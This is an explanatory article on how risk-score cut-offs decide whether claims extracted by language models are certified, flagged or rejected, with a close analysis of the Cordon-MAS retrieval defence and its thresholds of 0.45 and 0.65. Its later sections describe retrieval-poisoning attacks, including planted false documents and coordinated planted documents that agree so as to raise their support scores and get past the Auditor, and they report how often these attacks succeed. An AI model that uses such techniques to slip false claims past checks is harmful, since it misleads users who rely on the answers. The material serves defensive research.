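# Risk-score thresholds for accepting, flagging or rejecting claims extracted by AI models

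## What happens between a model extracting a claim and a system accepting it?

In claim extraction, a language model takes individual factual statements out of a text so that a person or program can check them one at a time. Fact-checkers of machine-written text use it, as do companies that turn invoices into database entries and developers whose question-answering systems search a collection of documents before answering. Because extracted claims are sometimes wrong, many systems give each claim a risk score, which is higher the less the claim deserves trust, and compare it with fixed cut-off values. Depending on the result, the system certifies the claim and uses it, flags it and holds it as uncertain, or rejects it and discards it. Some systems score trust, support or confidence instead, so high numbers are good and the comparison is reversed.

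Scoring each claim, rather than the whole answer, helps readers decide which claims to trust. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) gives the example of an answer with four claims, three of them correct. With only a confidence of 0.7 for the whole answer, the reader can't tell which sentences are reliable.

### One claim, from document to answer

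*Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering system meant to withstand documents that an attacker has planted in the collection. In one of its examples, a user asks about coltsfoot, a medicinal herb. The search component returns ten documents, and one of them, planted by the attacker, contains the sentence "Research demonstrates Coltsfoot supports sleep".

A language model reads the ten documents and writes a short structured record for each relevant statement. For this sentence, the record holds an entity (Coltsfoot), a relation (supports), an object (sleep), the source document and its rank in the search results. The model is instructed to record what the text contains without judging whether it is true, so the record reproduces the sentence's claim accurately even though the claim is false.

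The next step uses only the records. It computes the fraction of claims about coltsfoot from other documents that agree with this one (the support). It also estimates how far the final answer would shift without the claim (the influence). The risk score is the influence multiplied by one minus the support. If no other document agrees and the influence is 0.8, the score is 0.8 × (1 − 0) = 0.8. Yu and colleagues certify claims that score up to 0.45, reject those above 0.65 and flag the rest, so the system would reject this claim. If half of the other coltsfoot claims had agreed with it, the score would have been 0.4 and the system would have certified it.

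Once claims are certified, one model call decides whether they are enough to answer the question, too few, or in conflict with one another. A second call writes the answer from the certified claims without seeing the documents. If no certified claim bears on the question, the system refuses to answer.

The coltsfoot claim is wrong because its document is wrong, but a model can also extract a wrong claim from a correct document. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) gives the example of an invoice dated February 12, 2024, for $1,530.00, from which a model extracted the impossible date 2024-02-31 and the amount 1530.50. The paper's scoring method gave the date a trust score of 0.03 and the amount 0.16, compared with 0.99 for the vendor's name. Goh and Mueller both work for Cleanlab, the company that developed the method. A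 scorer that compares each claim with its own document catches errors like these but misses the one in the coltsfoot claim.

### How splitting decides what gets a score

A risk-score threshold can only be applied to the claims that were extracted, and different extraction methods produce very different sets of claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) compared four methods on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. In its test of whether the source text supports the claims, the number of claims per method ranged from 7,420 to 27,717. The method with the most claims was also the least faithful, with about 11 per cent of its claims going beyond what the source said, before any scoring took place.

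Extraction can also make a claim misleading by dropping its context. *Claimify*, Microsoft's post on the extraction method that Metropolitansky and Larson developed, gives the example of a sentence saying that the World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers when member countries failed to comply with their obligations. If the claim were shortened to "The World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers", it would probably fail a fact-check, because there is ample evidence that the organisation works to reduce them. It would probably pass with the condition included. A scorer could therefore assess the shortened claim correctly and still mislead a reader about the original sentence.

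Claimify tries to prevent this in four stages. It splits the text into sentences and keeps the surrounding context with each, drops sentences with nothing verifiable, drops sentences whose ambiguity the context cannot resolve, and then writes standalone claims from the rest. Metropolitansky and Larson found that the ambiguous sentences made up at most 5.4 per cent of the total for any model they tested. Those sentences never receive a score, so the system neither accepts nor rejects them, whatever the threshold.

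### Where scores come from

The signal in the coltsfoot example is agreement between sources, measured as the fraction of documents that agree. If two of three other claims agree, support is 0.67. That does not mean the claim has a 67 per cent chance of being true, because the sources may have copied one another.

An entailment model is a smaller language model trained on pairs of texts to classify whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. It outputs a probability for that classification, which is little guide to whether the second text is true if the first is unreliable. The classification can also be inaccurate. On 80 claims that Metropolitansky and Larson labelled by hand, an entailment model's labels differed from theirs on 32 in one set-up and on 12 in another, while the labels from a general language model with a prompt written for the task differed on five.

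Developers can also ask the model how confident it is. In one version, which *SeSE* (2025) uses as a baseline, the model chooses from options such as "Unlikely (40%)" and "Even chance (50%)", and the percentage becomes the score. The wording of the prompt can change this score. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) kept 99 trivia answers from each of two models fixed and asked for confidence again, using prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The rewording moved the scores of between 4 and 9 per cent of the answers across a cut-off of 0.8.

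The last common source is agreement between repeated samples, measured by asking the model the same question several times and counting how often the claim comes back. This catches guesses, which tend to vary, but misses errors that the model makes every time. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers per question and found unanimous support for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. These counts are small, but they show that a claim can have full agreement and still be wrong.

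Many systems combine several signals, some of which may rest on values chosen by convention. One component of the invoice scorer prompts a model to list the fields that look wrong, then assigns 0.1 to each listed field and 0.9 to the rest. Goh and Mueller set both values by hand and say they aim to detect errors, not to produce calibrated confidence. That is reasonable, but it means that a cut-off of, say, 0.2 on such a score guarantees nothing about how many claims beyond it are false.

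### Ten claims and two cut-offs

The table uses ten invented claims, six true and four false, to define the terms that evaluations use. The system certifies a claim if its risk score is at or below the certification cut-off, and rejects it if the score is above the rejection cut-off. The last two columns show the verdicts for two different certification cut-offs, with the rejection cut-off at 0.65 in both.

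| Risk score | Truth | Certify up to 0.45 | Certify up to 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | true | certified | certified |
| 0.12 | true | certified | certified |
| 0.20 | true | certified | certified |
| 0.31 | false | certified | flagged |
| 0.40 | true | certified | flagged |
| 0.48 | true | flagged | flagged |
| 0.56 | false | flagged | flagged |
| 0.63 | true | flagged | flagged |
| 0.72 | false | rejected | rejected |
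| 0.90 | false | rejected | rejected |

With cut-offs of 0.45 and 0.65, the system certifies five claims, flags three and rejects two. The claim with a risk score of 0.31 is a false certification, meaning that the system uses it although it is false. This one error is 20 per cent of the five certified claims and 25 per cent of the four false claims. Both figures are correct, so a reader has to check which one a paper reports.

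A false rejection is the opposite error, the discarding of a true and supported claim. There is none here, but a rejection cut-off of 0.60 would produce one, at 0.63. Coverage is the share of claims on which the system commits itself instead of withholding. It is seven in ten in this case, five certified and two rejected. (In a system with a single cut-off, which either uses a claim or withholds it, coverage is simply the share it uses.)

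Lowering the certification cut-off to 0.30 removes the false certification, and the three claims now certified are all true. But the system no longer uses the true claim at 0.40, and coverage falls from seven in ten to five in ten.

Only two verdicts changed, those at 0.31 and 0.40. With the scores fixed, moving a cut-off changes the verdict only on claims whose scores lie between the old value and the new one. Moving the cut-off from 0.45 to 0.41 would have changed no verdicts in the table. Agreement among three samples can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so if agreement is the score, every cut-off from 0.35 to 0.65 gives the same verdicts. How much a cut-off matters therefore depends on how many claims score near it and how many of those are false, neither of which can be known from the cut-off alone. The effect on final answers is harder to predict, because a reclassified claim may be redundant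 or may be the only evidence the answer had.

### Ranking and calibration

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of true claims certified against the share of false claims certified at every possible certification cut-off. In the example, a cut-off of 0.30 certifies three of the six true claims and none of the four false ones. A cut-off of 0.45 certifies four true claims and one false one, and a cut-off of 0.65 certifies all six true claims and two false ones. Changing the cut-off only selects a different point on the curve, so improving the curve itself requires a better score.

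The area under the curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a lower risk score than a randomly chosen false one. The ten claims form 24 such pairs, and 20 are in the right order, so the area is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared many scorers on five models' long answers to two sets of questions. The best claim-level scorer reached between 0.67 and 0.80, depending on the model and the questions. In those tests, a model's stated confidence did worse than checking whether repeated samples entail the claim. On short trivia answers, Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence did much better than sample agreement, at 0.94 to 0.96 against 0.77 to 0.79. The two studies used different tasks, models and ways of measuring agreement, so neither settles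 which kind of score is best.

A risk score can rank claims well without being calibrated. If it is calibrated, it can be read as a probability, so about 20 per cent of the claims scored 0.2 are false. Confidence scores run the other way, and Abbasli and colleagues explain that accepting a claim with a calibrated confidence of 0.85 carries about a 15 per cent risk of error. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, groups claims by score, takes the gap in each group between the average score and the actual share of false claims, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. In the example, the five lowest scores average 0.22 and one of those five claims is false, so the gap is small. The middle three average 0.56 with one false, and the top two average 0.81 with both false. The weighted average gap is 0.11, but ten claims are far too few for a reliable estimate.

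Halving all ten scores shows that the two properties are separate. The order and the ROC curve stay the same, but the highest score falls to 0.45, so a system that certifies claims scoring up to 0.45 now certifies all ten, including the four false ones. A cut-off copied from one scorer to another can fail in the same way.

Developers can repair calibration by rescaling scores to fit labelled examples, which Abbasli and colleagues note does not change the scores' ranking. The repair works only as well as those examples match the claims that come later. Bouchard and colleagues, who did not rescale, found that claim-level scorers rarely brought the calibration error below 0.1. With rescaling, Abbasli and colleagues' pipeline, using GPT-4o, had an error of 0.006 on trivia questions and 0.412 on TruthfulQA, a question set built around popular misconceptions. The two runs used different mixes of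 signals, so the questions may not explain the whole gap. Abbasli and colleagues attribute the high TruthfulQA error to the model stating misconceptions confidently, which the score then reflects.

### The share of false claims in the input

Even a fixed scorer with a fixed cut-off gives different results on different inputs. Let p be the share of false claims that come in, f the share of false claims that the system certifies, and t the share of true claims that it certifies. The share of false claims among the certified ones is then

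p × f / (p × f + (1 − p) × t).

At a cut-off of 0.45, the ten claims give f = 1/4 and t = 2/3. If 40 per cent of the input claims are false, as in the table, 20 per cent of the claims the system certifies are false. With the same scorer and cut-off, that share falls to 4 per cent if 10 per cent of the input is false, and rises to 60 per cent if 80 per cent is false.

Real inputs vary enough for this to matter. In the biographies that Bouchard and colleagues had models write, 79 per cent of GPT-4o's claims were true and 65 per cent of those from its smaller sibling GPT-4o-mini. Put through the same f and t, those shares would leave about 9 and 17 per cent of certified claims false. Splitting comes back in here as well. When the researchers graded the same biographies sentence by sentence, the true shares fell to 53 and 35 per cent, partly because one wrong detail spoils a whole sentence. (They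 also dropped subjective claims but kept every sentence, so the two sets are not quite alike.)

The formula assumes that f and t stay constant while p changes. This is plausible when the false claims are ordinary mistakes, similar to ones the scorer has processed before. But an attacker who knows how the score works can write false claims that score low, which raises f along with p. An error rate measured on ordinary documents is then a poor estimate of the rate on attacked ones.

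## How do the cut-offs 0.45 and 0.65 work in one published system?

Yu and colleagues published Cordon-MAS, the system in the coltsfoot example, in May 2026. It answers questions from documents that a search returns, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Telling a model to look out for contradictions between the documents helps only a little against planted documents. In Yu and colleagues' tests on two sets of questions, the instruction reduced the share of answers endorsing the planted claim from 34 to 24 per cent. They therefore kept the documents away from the model that writes the answer.

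In Yu and colleagues' system, prompted models carry out the four steps of the coltsfoot example. The Extractor produces the claim records, the Auditor gives the verdicts, the Gate checks whether the evidence is enough, and the Synthesizer writes the answer. The Auditor uses the cut-offs of 0.45 and 0.65.

### The formula

The risk score is

R = I × (1 − S),

where I is the claim's influence on the answer and S is its support from comparable claims in other documents, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

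R is a product of two numbers between 0 and 1, so it can't exceed either of them. A claim's support therefore limits its risk score, however much the claim influences the answer. The table gives the maximum score for several levels of support, along with the influence at which the system withholds a claim (flags or rejects it) and the influence at which it rejects the claim.

| Support S | Highest possible R | Withheld if I is above | Rejected if I is above |
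|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.75 | never |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.90 | never |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | never | never |

If a claim's support is 0.5, meaning that half of the comparable claims agree with it, the system never rejects it and flags it only if its influence is above 0.9. If support is 0.55 or higher, the system certifies the claim whatever its influence.

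### The reasons for the values

Yu and colleagues defend the cut-offs in an appendix. They argue mainly that a claim can score above 0.65 only if its influence is above 0.65 and its support is below 0.35, so the system rejects only claims with both high influence and low support.

This is correct, but the two conditions aren't enough for rejection. A claim with influence 0.8 and support 0.3 meets both but scores 0.56, so the system flags it. A claim with influence 0.66 and support 0.34 also meets both but scores 0.44, so the system certifies it. To reject every claim that meets both conditions, the system would have to test influence and support separately instead of multiplying them.

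The argument works equally well for any other cut-off, so it does not justify choosing 0.65 in particular. For example, a score above 0.5 requires an influence above 0.5 and a support below 0.5, and a score above 0.8 requires an influence above 0.8 and a support below 0.2.

Yu and colleagues add that moving the rejection cut-off in either direction would do harm, but their examples don't match the formula. They write that a lower cut-off would reject clean claims with moderate support and low influence. But a claim with a support of 0.5 and an influence of 0.3 scores 0.15, so the cut-off would have to fall below 0.15 to reject it. They also write that a higher cut-off would let through planted claims with high influence and moderate support, but the system already certifies many of these. For example, a claim with an influence of 0.8 and a support of 0.5 scores 0.40, which is below the 0.45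 cut-off.

The paper gives less justification for 0.45 than for 0.65. It describes the uncertain band as a buffer for claims with one strong signal and one weak one, and says that the cut-offs favour safe certification over keeping as many true claims as possible. These reasons support having a buffer but don't explain why it should start at 0.45 instead of 0.35. Choosing between those values would require an estimate of how harmful each kind of error is, which the paper doesn't give.

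### Which cut-off affects the answer

The Gate and the Synthesizer receive only certified claims, so neither flagged nor rejected claims affect the answer. Moving the rejection cut-off from 0.65 to 0.50 or 0.90 would change some labels but no answers. Of the two cut-offs, only 0.45 affects the answer, although most of Yu and colleagues' appendix is about 0.65.

One of the paper's main statistics, that the Auditor rejects 86 per cent of planted claims, would also be the same for any rejection cut-off. It is an average over five datasets, and the rate for each dataset is the share of planted claims that the system did not certify. On FiQA, a set of finance questions, the system certified 12 of 33 planted claims, so Yu and colleagues report a rejection rate of 64 per cent.

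### True claims with only one source

If no other document agrees with a claim, S is 0 and R equals I, so the system withholds the claim if its influence is above 0.45. This blocks claims from a planted document that no other document supports, but it also blocks claims from a genuine document in the same position. Suppose a user asks for the dose used in a drug trial, and only one document in the collection reports it. The claim that gives the dose has a high influence because it answers the question, so the system withholds it.

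Without an attack, Cordon-MAS answered 60 per cent of questions on average and refused the rest. The rate was 79 per cent on MS MARCO (web search questions), 74 per cent on SciFact (scientific claims to verify), 58 per cent on FiQA, 50 per cent on Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google) and 40 per cent on HotpotQA, where an answer needs facts from more than one document. Yu and colleagues attribute the low HotpotQA figure to the Extractor, which handles each document separately and so misses chains of reasoning across documents. These figures don't show how many refusals came from the 0.45 cut-off and how many from the Extractor or the Gate.

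Tests of another defence suggest that questions with single-source answers can account for much of the lost accuracy. Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, tested a filter that deletes groups of closely related passages before the model reads them. On Natural Questions without an attack, 80 per cent of the questions on which the filter lowered accuracy had supporting evidence in only one source. That percentage doesn't apply to Cordon-MAS, which works differently, but both defences put single-source answers at risk.

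Refusals also prevent wrong answers, so the cost depends on the dataset. Yu and colleagues had a language model grade the answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Multiplying their answer rates by their grades gives the following outcomes per 100 unattacked questions:

| Dataset | Cordon-MAS: correct | Cordon-MAS: incorrect | Undefended: correct | Undefended: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
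| SciFact | 64 | 3 | 46 | 30 |
| Natural Questions | 39 | 3 | 66 | 14 |

The cut-offs were the same on SciFact and Natural Questions. The defended system gave more correct answers and fewer incorrect ones on SciFact, but on Natural Questions it gave 27 fewer correct answers and avoided 11 incorrect ones.

### Other cut-offs, earlier and later in the system

The value of S depends on when two claims count as agreeing. In Yu and colleagues' algorithm, the claims must come from different documents and be about the same entity. Their relations must match or belong to the same one of five groups of synonyms, such as "supports", "confirms" and "shows". The number of words their objects share, divided by the number of distinct words across both objects, must also be above 0.5.

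That last value is also a cut-off, and small differences in wording can decide which side of it a pair falls on. The objects "sleep" and "better sleep" share one of two words, which gives exactly 0.5, so the claims do not agree. The objects "50 mg per day" and "500 mg per day" share three of five words, which gives 0.6, so the claims agree despite the tenfold difference in dose. The synonym groups have similar gaps. "Improves" is in none of them, so "improves sleep" does not count as support for "supports sleep".

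One such decision can change a verdict. Suppose a claim has an influence of 0.8 and four comparable claims from other documents. If one of the four agrees, R is 0.6 and the system flags the claim. If a second one agrees, R is 0.4 and the system certifies it. A researcher who varied the certification cut-off but not the word-overlap rule would miss this source of variation.

The Auditor's prompt requires the model to state the fraction of comparable claims that agree, note suspicious patterns and choose one of three labels: high risk, uncertain or low risk. The model does not have to report the claim's influence or R, so it is unclear where R comes from. Neither the prompt nor the two appendices that discuss the cut-offs give a rule connecting the labels to R. If the model chooses the label directly, 0.45 and 0.65 only describe the verdicts, and changing these cut-offs would not change any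 verdict.

A program would need a value for influence to compute R. Measuring influence directly would mean rewriting the answer without each claim in turn, but Yu and colleagues count only three or four model calls per question. The value is therefore probably a model's estimate, which could change with the wording of the prompt, as stated confidence did in Meyer and colleagues' tests.

A later version of the Auditor adds further cut-offs and has the model use its existing knowledge to rate how plausible each claim is. A claim with a plausibility below 0.3 gets a risk score of at least 0.7, which is above the rejection cut-off. If all the claims agree on something doubtful that nothing independent verifies, each gets a risk score of at least 0.6, which is in the uncertain band. These minimum scores only work with cut-offs near the current ones. For example, if the certification cut-off were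 0.60, the system could certify the doubtful claims that the second rule is meant to catch.

The Gate comes after the Auditor and has its own rule for how much evidence an answer needs. At first, it refused to answer if two or fewer documents supported the answer. Yu and colleagues relaxed the rule so that one certified claim was enough, and the Gate refused single-source claims only when confidence in them was low. This was the second of three prompt changes that raised the share of SciFact questions answered, which started at 14 per cent. The first change limited the Extractor to claims relevant to the question and raised the share to 32 per cent. The relaxed Gate raised it to 58 per cent, and an instruction to the Synthesizer to trust the Gate's decision raised it to 74 per cent.

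It is unclear which Gate rule produced the published results, because the Gate prompt in the paper still contains an instruction to refuse whenever the only evidence comes from a single document. That instruction contradicts the relaxed rule, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose between the two rules.

Most planted documents never produce a claim for the Auditor to score. On average, the search returned 151 planted documents per dataset, and the Extractor took claims from only 42 of them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a better Extractor could pass more planted claims to the later stages, and that the true attack success rate could then be higher.

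### Attack success with and without the Auditor

The main test used about 50 questions from each of the five datasets. A language model judged whether each answer endorsed the attacker's false claim. Five of Cordon-MAS's 241 answers did (2.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.8 to 4.8 per cent), compared with 27.5 per cent of answers from undefended RAG.

In this test, a refusal counts as a successful defence, so a low enough certification cut-off would reduce the attack success rate to zero by making the system refuse every question. The 2.1 per cent attack success rate therefore has to be read together with the share of unattacked questions that the system answers, which is 60 per cent.

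Yu and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. Without the Auditor, average attack success rose from 6 to 41 per cent. Without the Gate, it rose to 29 per cent. (The complete system's 6 per cent is higher than the 2.1 per cent in the main test because these were separate runs.)

Without the Auditor, every claim is certified, as if the certification cut-off were 1. The experiment therefore provides a second measurement of attack success, 41 per cent at a cut-off of 1, compared with about 6 per cent at 0.45. It doesn't show how attack success rises between those cut-offs. The rate could climb steeply just above 0.45 or stay low until 0.9.

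Without its Auditor, the system did worse than a model with no defence. The runs weren't identical, but the Synthesizer's instructions may explain this. The Synthesizer must use only the claims it receives and ignore its own knowledge, whereas an undefended model can use its own knowledge to reject a planted document. In one example, a planted document placed tracheids, which are water-carrying plant cells, in the wrong tissue, and the undefended model still gave the right one.

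Other defences have also led models to give the attacker's answer when they otherwise would not have. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same 100 HotpotQA questions with and without an adapted version of a defence called TrustRAG. They searched the answers for the attacker's text and found that the defence removed it from 20 answers and added it to 20 others. When they read all 40 pairs, they confirmed 16 of the removals but only 6 of the additions. In the other 14 apparent additions, the defended answer mentioned the false claim but questioned or rejected it.

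The results without the Auditor also help explain why Cordon-MAS works. Yu and colleagues credit its architecture, noting that attack success stayed between 0 and 6 per cent with three different language models. In *TriShieldRAG*, an outside description of the system, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) agree that its design rules out one class of attack, because persuasive wording in a document can't reach the model that writes the answer. But a false claim remains false when the Extractor turns it into a structured record, and keeping the Synthesizer away from the documents did not stop such claims when the Auditor was missing. For this kind of attack, the low success rate depends on the verdicts and on whatever determines them.

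### Planted documents that agree with one another

An attacker who knows the formula can plant several documents that make the same claim. Each one then supports the others, which raises S. The repetition may also lower I, because if one of three matching claims is removed, the other two can still produce the same answer. A higher S and a lower I both reduce the risk score.

Suppose the attacker planted six of ten comparable claims, each from a different document. Each planted claim agrees with five of the other nine, so its support is 0.56 and the system certifies it whatever its influence. The attacker may need far fewer documents, because support counts only claims about the same entity. If only two honest documents address the point, the claims in three planted documents each have a support of 0.5, and the system certifies them unless their influence is above 0.9.

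Yu and colleagues tested this attack and found that 70.3 per cent of planted claims got past the Auditor. They report that 63.3 per cent got through the whole system, but an appendix labels the same figure as the share of queries certified, so it may not measure how many answers endorsed the false claim. Another appendix gives attack success rates of only 8 per cent on SciFact and 10 per cent on Natural Questions. Yu and colleagues estimated these lower figures by scaling the rates at which claims passed the Auditor, rather than by judging the answers.

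A second attack, which did produce judged answers, used five planted documents per question, each presenting the false claim as a recent correction of an earlier view. On SciFact, the original Auditor certified 64 per cent of the planted claims, and the attack succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent without any defence. With the plausibility check, the Auditor certified 32 per cent, and the attack's success rate fell to 26 per cent.

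Li and colleagues found the same weakness in two other defences that rely on agreement between sources. The model received five passages per question, up to three of which were planted. The attack succeeded 23 per cent of the time with one planted passage, 52 per cent with two and 59 per cent with three. An attack can therefore succeed without a majority of planted passages, since two that agree may outweigh three genuine ones that give different answers. Some of the increase may arise because questions that attract more planted passages are also harder.

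On SciFact, the rate at which Cordon-MAS endorsed the false claim varied greatly with the sample of questions. With the original Auditor, the rate was 2.0 per cent in the main test (1 of 50 answers) and 46.9 per cent on a new sample of about 100 questions. With the plausibility check added, the rate on the new sample was 26.5 per cent.

The same cut-offs gave very different results on two samples of SciFact questions. According to Yu and colleagues' counts, the Auditor certified none of the 40 planted claims extracted on SciFact in their 50-question evaluation. On the new, larger sample, the original Auditor certified nearly all the planted claims. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the questions drawn, because the search returned more planted documents for the new sample, and more groups of those documents agreed with one another. They consider the larger sample more reliable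 for SciFact, but kept the earlier figure in the main text because they had tested the competing defences on 50 questions.

The amount of agreement in the main test is also unclear. According to an appendix, the standard attack plants one document per question. But the search returned 238 planted documents for SciFact's 50 questions, or nearly five per question, compared with about one per question on MS MARCO.

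### Does an almost empty band make the cut-offs safe?

Yu and colleagues report that fewer than 5 per cent of claims fell in the uncertain band, and conclude that most of the Auditor's decisions are clear-cut. If the certification cut-off rose from 0.45 to 0.65, the additional claims certified would therefore be fewer than 5 per cent of the total.

Lowering the cut-off from 0.45 to 0.35 would make the system also withhold claims that score between those two values. Yu and colleagues don't report how many claims fall in that range. They include influential claims with moderate support, even when that support comes from other planted documents.

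Even 5 per cent of claims could matter when the attack success rate is only 2.1 per cent of answers. The Extractor produced 210 planted claims across the five datasets, and 5 per cent of those is about ten. If those ten were in the band, the cut-off was raised to certify them, and each led to one more endorsed answer, the total would rise from 5 to 15 of 241 answers. By this rough calculation, attack success would be 6.2 per cent, three times the published figure. This is a pessimistic case, since the Gate would probably block some of the ten. The paper doesn't give the number of planted claims in the band.

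An almost empty band can also mean that the test was easy. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) studied filters that score whole documents and found that some standard sets of planted documents have features that make them easy to detect. In their medical test set, for example, every planted document was much shorter than the real ones. Scores then cluster at the two extremes, and any cut-off between them gives the same verdicts. They replaced a fixed cut-off with one based on error costs in 26 test settings, and in 12 of them no decision changed.

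They then padded the planted medical documents to normal length with shuffled words. Their own scorer still usually ranked planted documents above clean ones (area under the ROC curve 0.953), but at its fixed cut-off it missed 98.6 per cent of the planted documents. It had missed none before the padding, but only because no document scored near the cut-off.

Cordon-MAS was tested against a different attack and scores claims, so this doesn't prove that its test was easy. The second SciFact sample suggests that Cordon-MAS's scores can shift in the same way, since planted claims that had been above 0.45 were almost all below it. If the Auditor assigns its labels directly, a simpler explanation for the empty band is that the model seldom assigns "uncertain".

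Recomputing the results at many cut-offs would resolve much of the uncertainty about these two values. If the system stores R for every claim, a researcher only has to rerun the Gate and the Synthesizer on questions where the set of certified claims changes. Yu and colleagues leave this analysis to future work, which would report attack success and accuracy for each dataset.

A limit derived by reasoning can be far from the measured one, as Mohanty and colleagues found with their own defence. By counting documents, they had concluded that their system would recover the correct answer as long as fewer than half of the retrieved documents were planted. When they varied the planted share in a controlled test, the limit was 0.21, and on other collections it was 0.25 and 0.56. Even with a planted share of 0.2, 13 per cent of attacks succeeded.

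## What would make one cut-off better than another?

A threshold sweep would show how many false claims a system certifies, and how many true ones it loses, at each cut-off. To choose one, a developer also has to decide how much each kind of error matters. Certifying a wrong drug dose may do far more harm than discarding a correct one. In a search for leads that people will check anyway, discarding a true claim may be worse than certifying a false one. Around 1970, statisticians and engineers worked out how to calculate cut-offs from the harm each kind of mistake would do and the probability that each claim is false.

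### From costs to cut-offs

Let p be the probability that a claim is false, A the loss from a false certification, B the loss from a false rejection and c the loss from flagging a claim, such as the time of the person who then checks it. Correct certifications and rejections have no loss, so certifying the claim has an expected loss of A × p and rejecting it has an expected loss of B × (1 − p). Flagging it has a loss of c whether or not the claim is true.

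The best verdict is the cheapest one. Certifying costs no more than flagging if A × p ≤ c, and rejecting costs no more than flagging if B × (1 − p) ≤ c. Solving each condition for p gives the two cut-offs:

certify if p ≤ c/A,

reject if p ≥ 1 − c/B.

The system flags everything in between. This uncertain band exists only if c/A is below 1 − c/B, that is, if c/A + c/B < 1. Otherwise, flagging never has the lowest expected loss, and the system needs only one cut-off, at p = B/(A + B), where certifying and rejecting have the same expected loss.

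Suppose a false certification carries a loss of 10, a false rejection a loss of 2 and flagging a loss of 0.5. The certification cut-off is then 0.5/10 = 0.05 and the rejection cut-off is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. If the system couldn't flag claims, the single cut-off would be 2/12, or about 0.17. Reducing the loss from flagging to 0.25 would widen the range of scores that are flagged, moving the cut-offs to 0.025 and 0.875.

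The table compares several cut-offs on the ten invented claims from the first section, using the same costs. The expected cost is calculated as if the risk scores were exact probabilities, and the actual cost is calculated from whether each claim is listed as true or false.

| Cut-offs | Certified | Flagged | Rejected | Expected cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.75 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
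| 0.17, no flagging | 2 | 0 | 8 | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| 0.30 and 0.65 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.45 and 0.65 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 13.1 | 11.5 |

The derived cut-offs have the lowest expected cost, but they leave eight of the ten claims for someone to check. The pair 0.30 and 0.65 had a lower actual cost on these ten claims because the two extra claims it certified, with scores of 0.12 and 0.20, were both true. If the scores were exact probabilities, there would have been a 30 per cent chance that at least one of those two claims was false, which would have added 10 to the cost.

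The certification cut-off limits the risk of each certified claim separately. If the scores are calibrated and the cut-off is 0.05, the share of certified claims that are false will usually be well under 5 per cent, because most of them score below the cut-off. A developer who instead raises the cut-off until 5 per cent of all certified claims are false will certify some claims that it would be better to flag.

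The derivation also assumes that the harms from errors on separate claims can be summed. In a question-answering system they often can't, because a lost claim may be redundant and one false claim can spoil an otherwise correct answer.

### What 0.45 and 0.65 would imply

The same equations can be solved for the relative costs when the cut-offs are known. If 0.45 and 0.65 are cut-offs on a probability, then c/A = 0.45 and c/B = 0.35. A false certification therefore costs 2.2 times as much as flagging a claim, and a false rejection costs 2.9 times as much as flagging one. A false certification costs 0.78 times as much as a false rejection.

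That is the reverse of a safety-first policy, although Yu and colleagues describe their cut-offs for Cordon-MAS as favouring safe certification. For any certification cut-off a and rejection cut-off r, the implied ratio A/B is (1 − r)/a, which exceeds 1 only if the two cut-offs add up to less than 1. Here they are 0.45 and 0.65, which add up to 1.10. Treating a false certification as five times as bad as a false rejection, while keeping the rejection cut-off at 0.65, would require a certification cut-off of 0.07.

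Cordon-MAS withholds both flagged and rejected claims from the answer, so a fairer reading treats 0.45 as a single cut-off between using a claim and losing it. Then B/(A + B) = 0.45, which makes a false certification 1.2 times as bad as losing a true claim. This reverses which error counts as worse, but a policy that puts safety first would give false certifications much more weight.

Both readings require a calibrated risk score, and nothing in the score's formula makes it a probability. Suppose labelled examples showed that 2 per cent of claims scoring near 0.45 were false. The certification cut-off would then imply that certifying a false claim is 50 times as bad as flagging a claim. If 60 per cent were false, it would imply that certifying a false claim is only 1.7 times as bad.

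The ratio of 0.78 therefore doesn't prove that the system is reckless, and the value 0.45 is not evidence that it is cautious. To find out which costs the cut-off suits, a researcher would need to label a sample of claims with scores near 0.45 and count the false ones. A developer who already knows the costs can label claims in the same way to find the score at which the share of false claims reaches c/A, and put the cut-off there.

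The formula also has a more charitable interpretation, though Yu and colleagues don't propose it. If lack of support stood for the probability that a claim is false, and influence for the harm it would do if false, their product would be the expected harm of certifying the claim. The cut-off of 0.45 would then be the harm of withholding a claim, on a scale where the most influential false claim does a harm of 1. This would explain why the score is a product, and why an influential claim needs more support than a minor one. It would not explain the cut-off of 0.65, because the case for rejecting a claim depends on what is lost if the claim is true. The interpretation also assumes that support measures how likely a claim is to be true, which it doesn't when the supporting documents are copied or planted.

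### Chow's rule for withholding a decision

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied pattern recognition systems, which assign an input such as a handwritten character to a class. In his terms, a system "rejects" an input when it declines to classify it, so his reject option corresponds to flagging a claim. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises his model as assigning one penalty to a wrong classification and another to abstaining. Under this model, the best strategy is to abstain whenever the expected penalty for classifying is higher than the penalty for abstaining.

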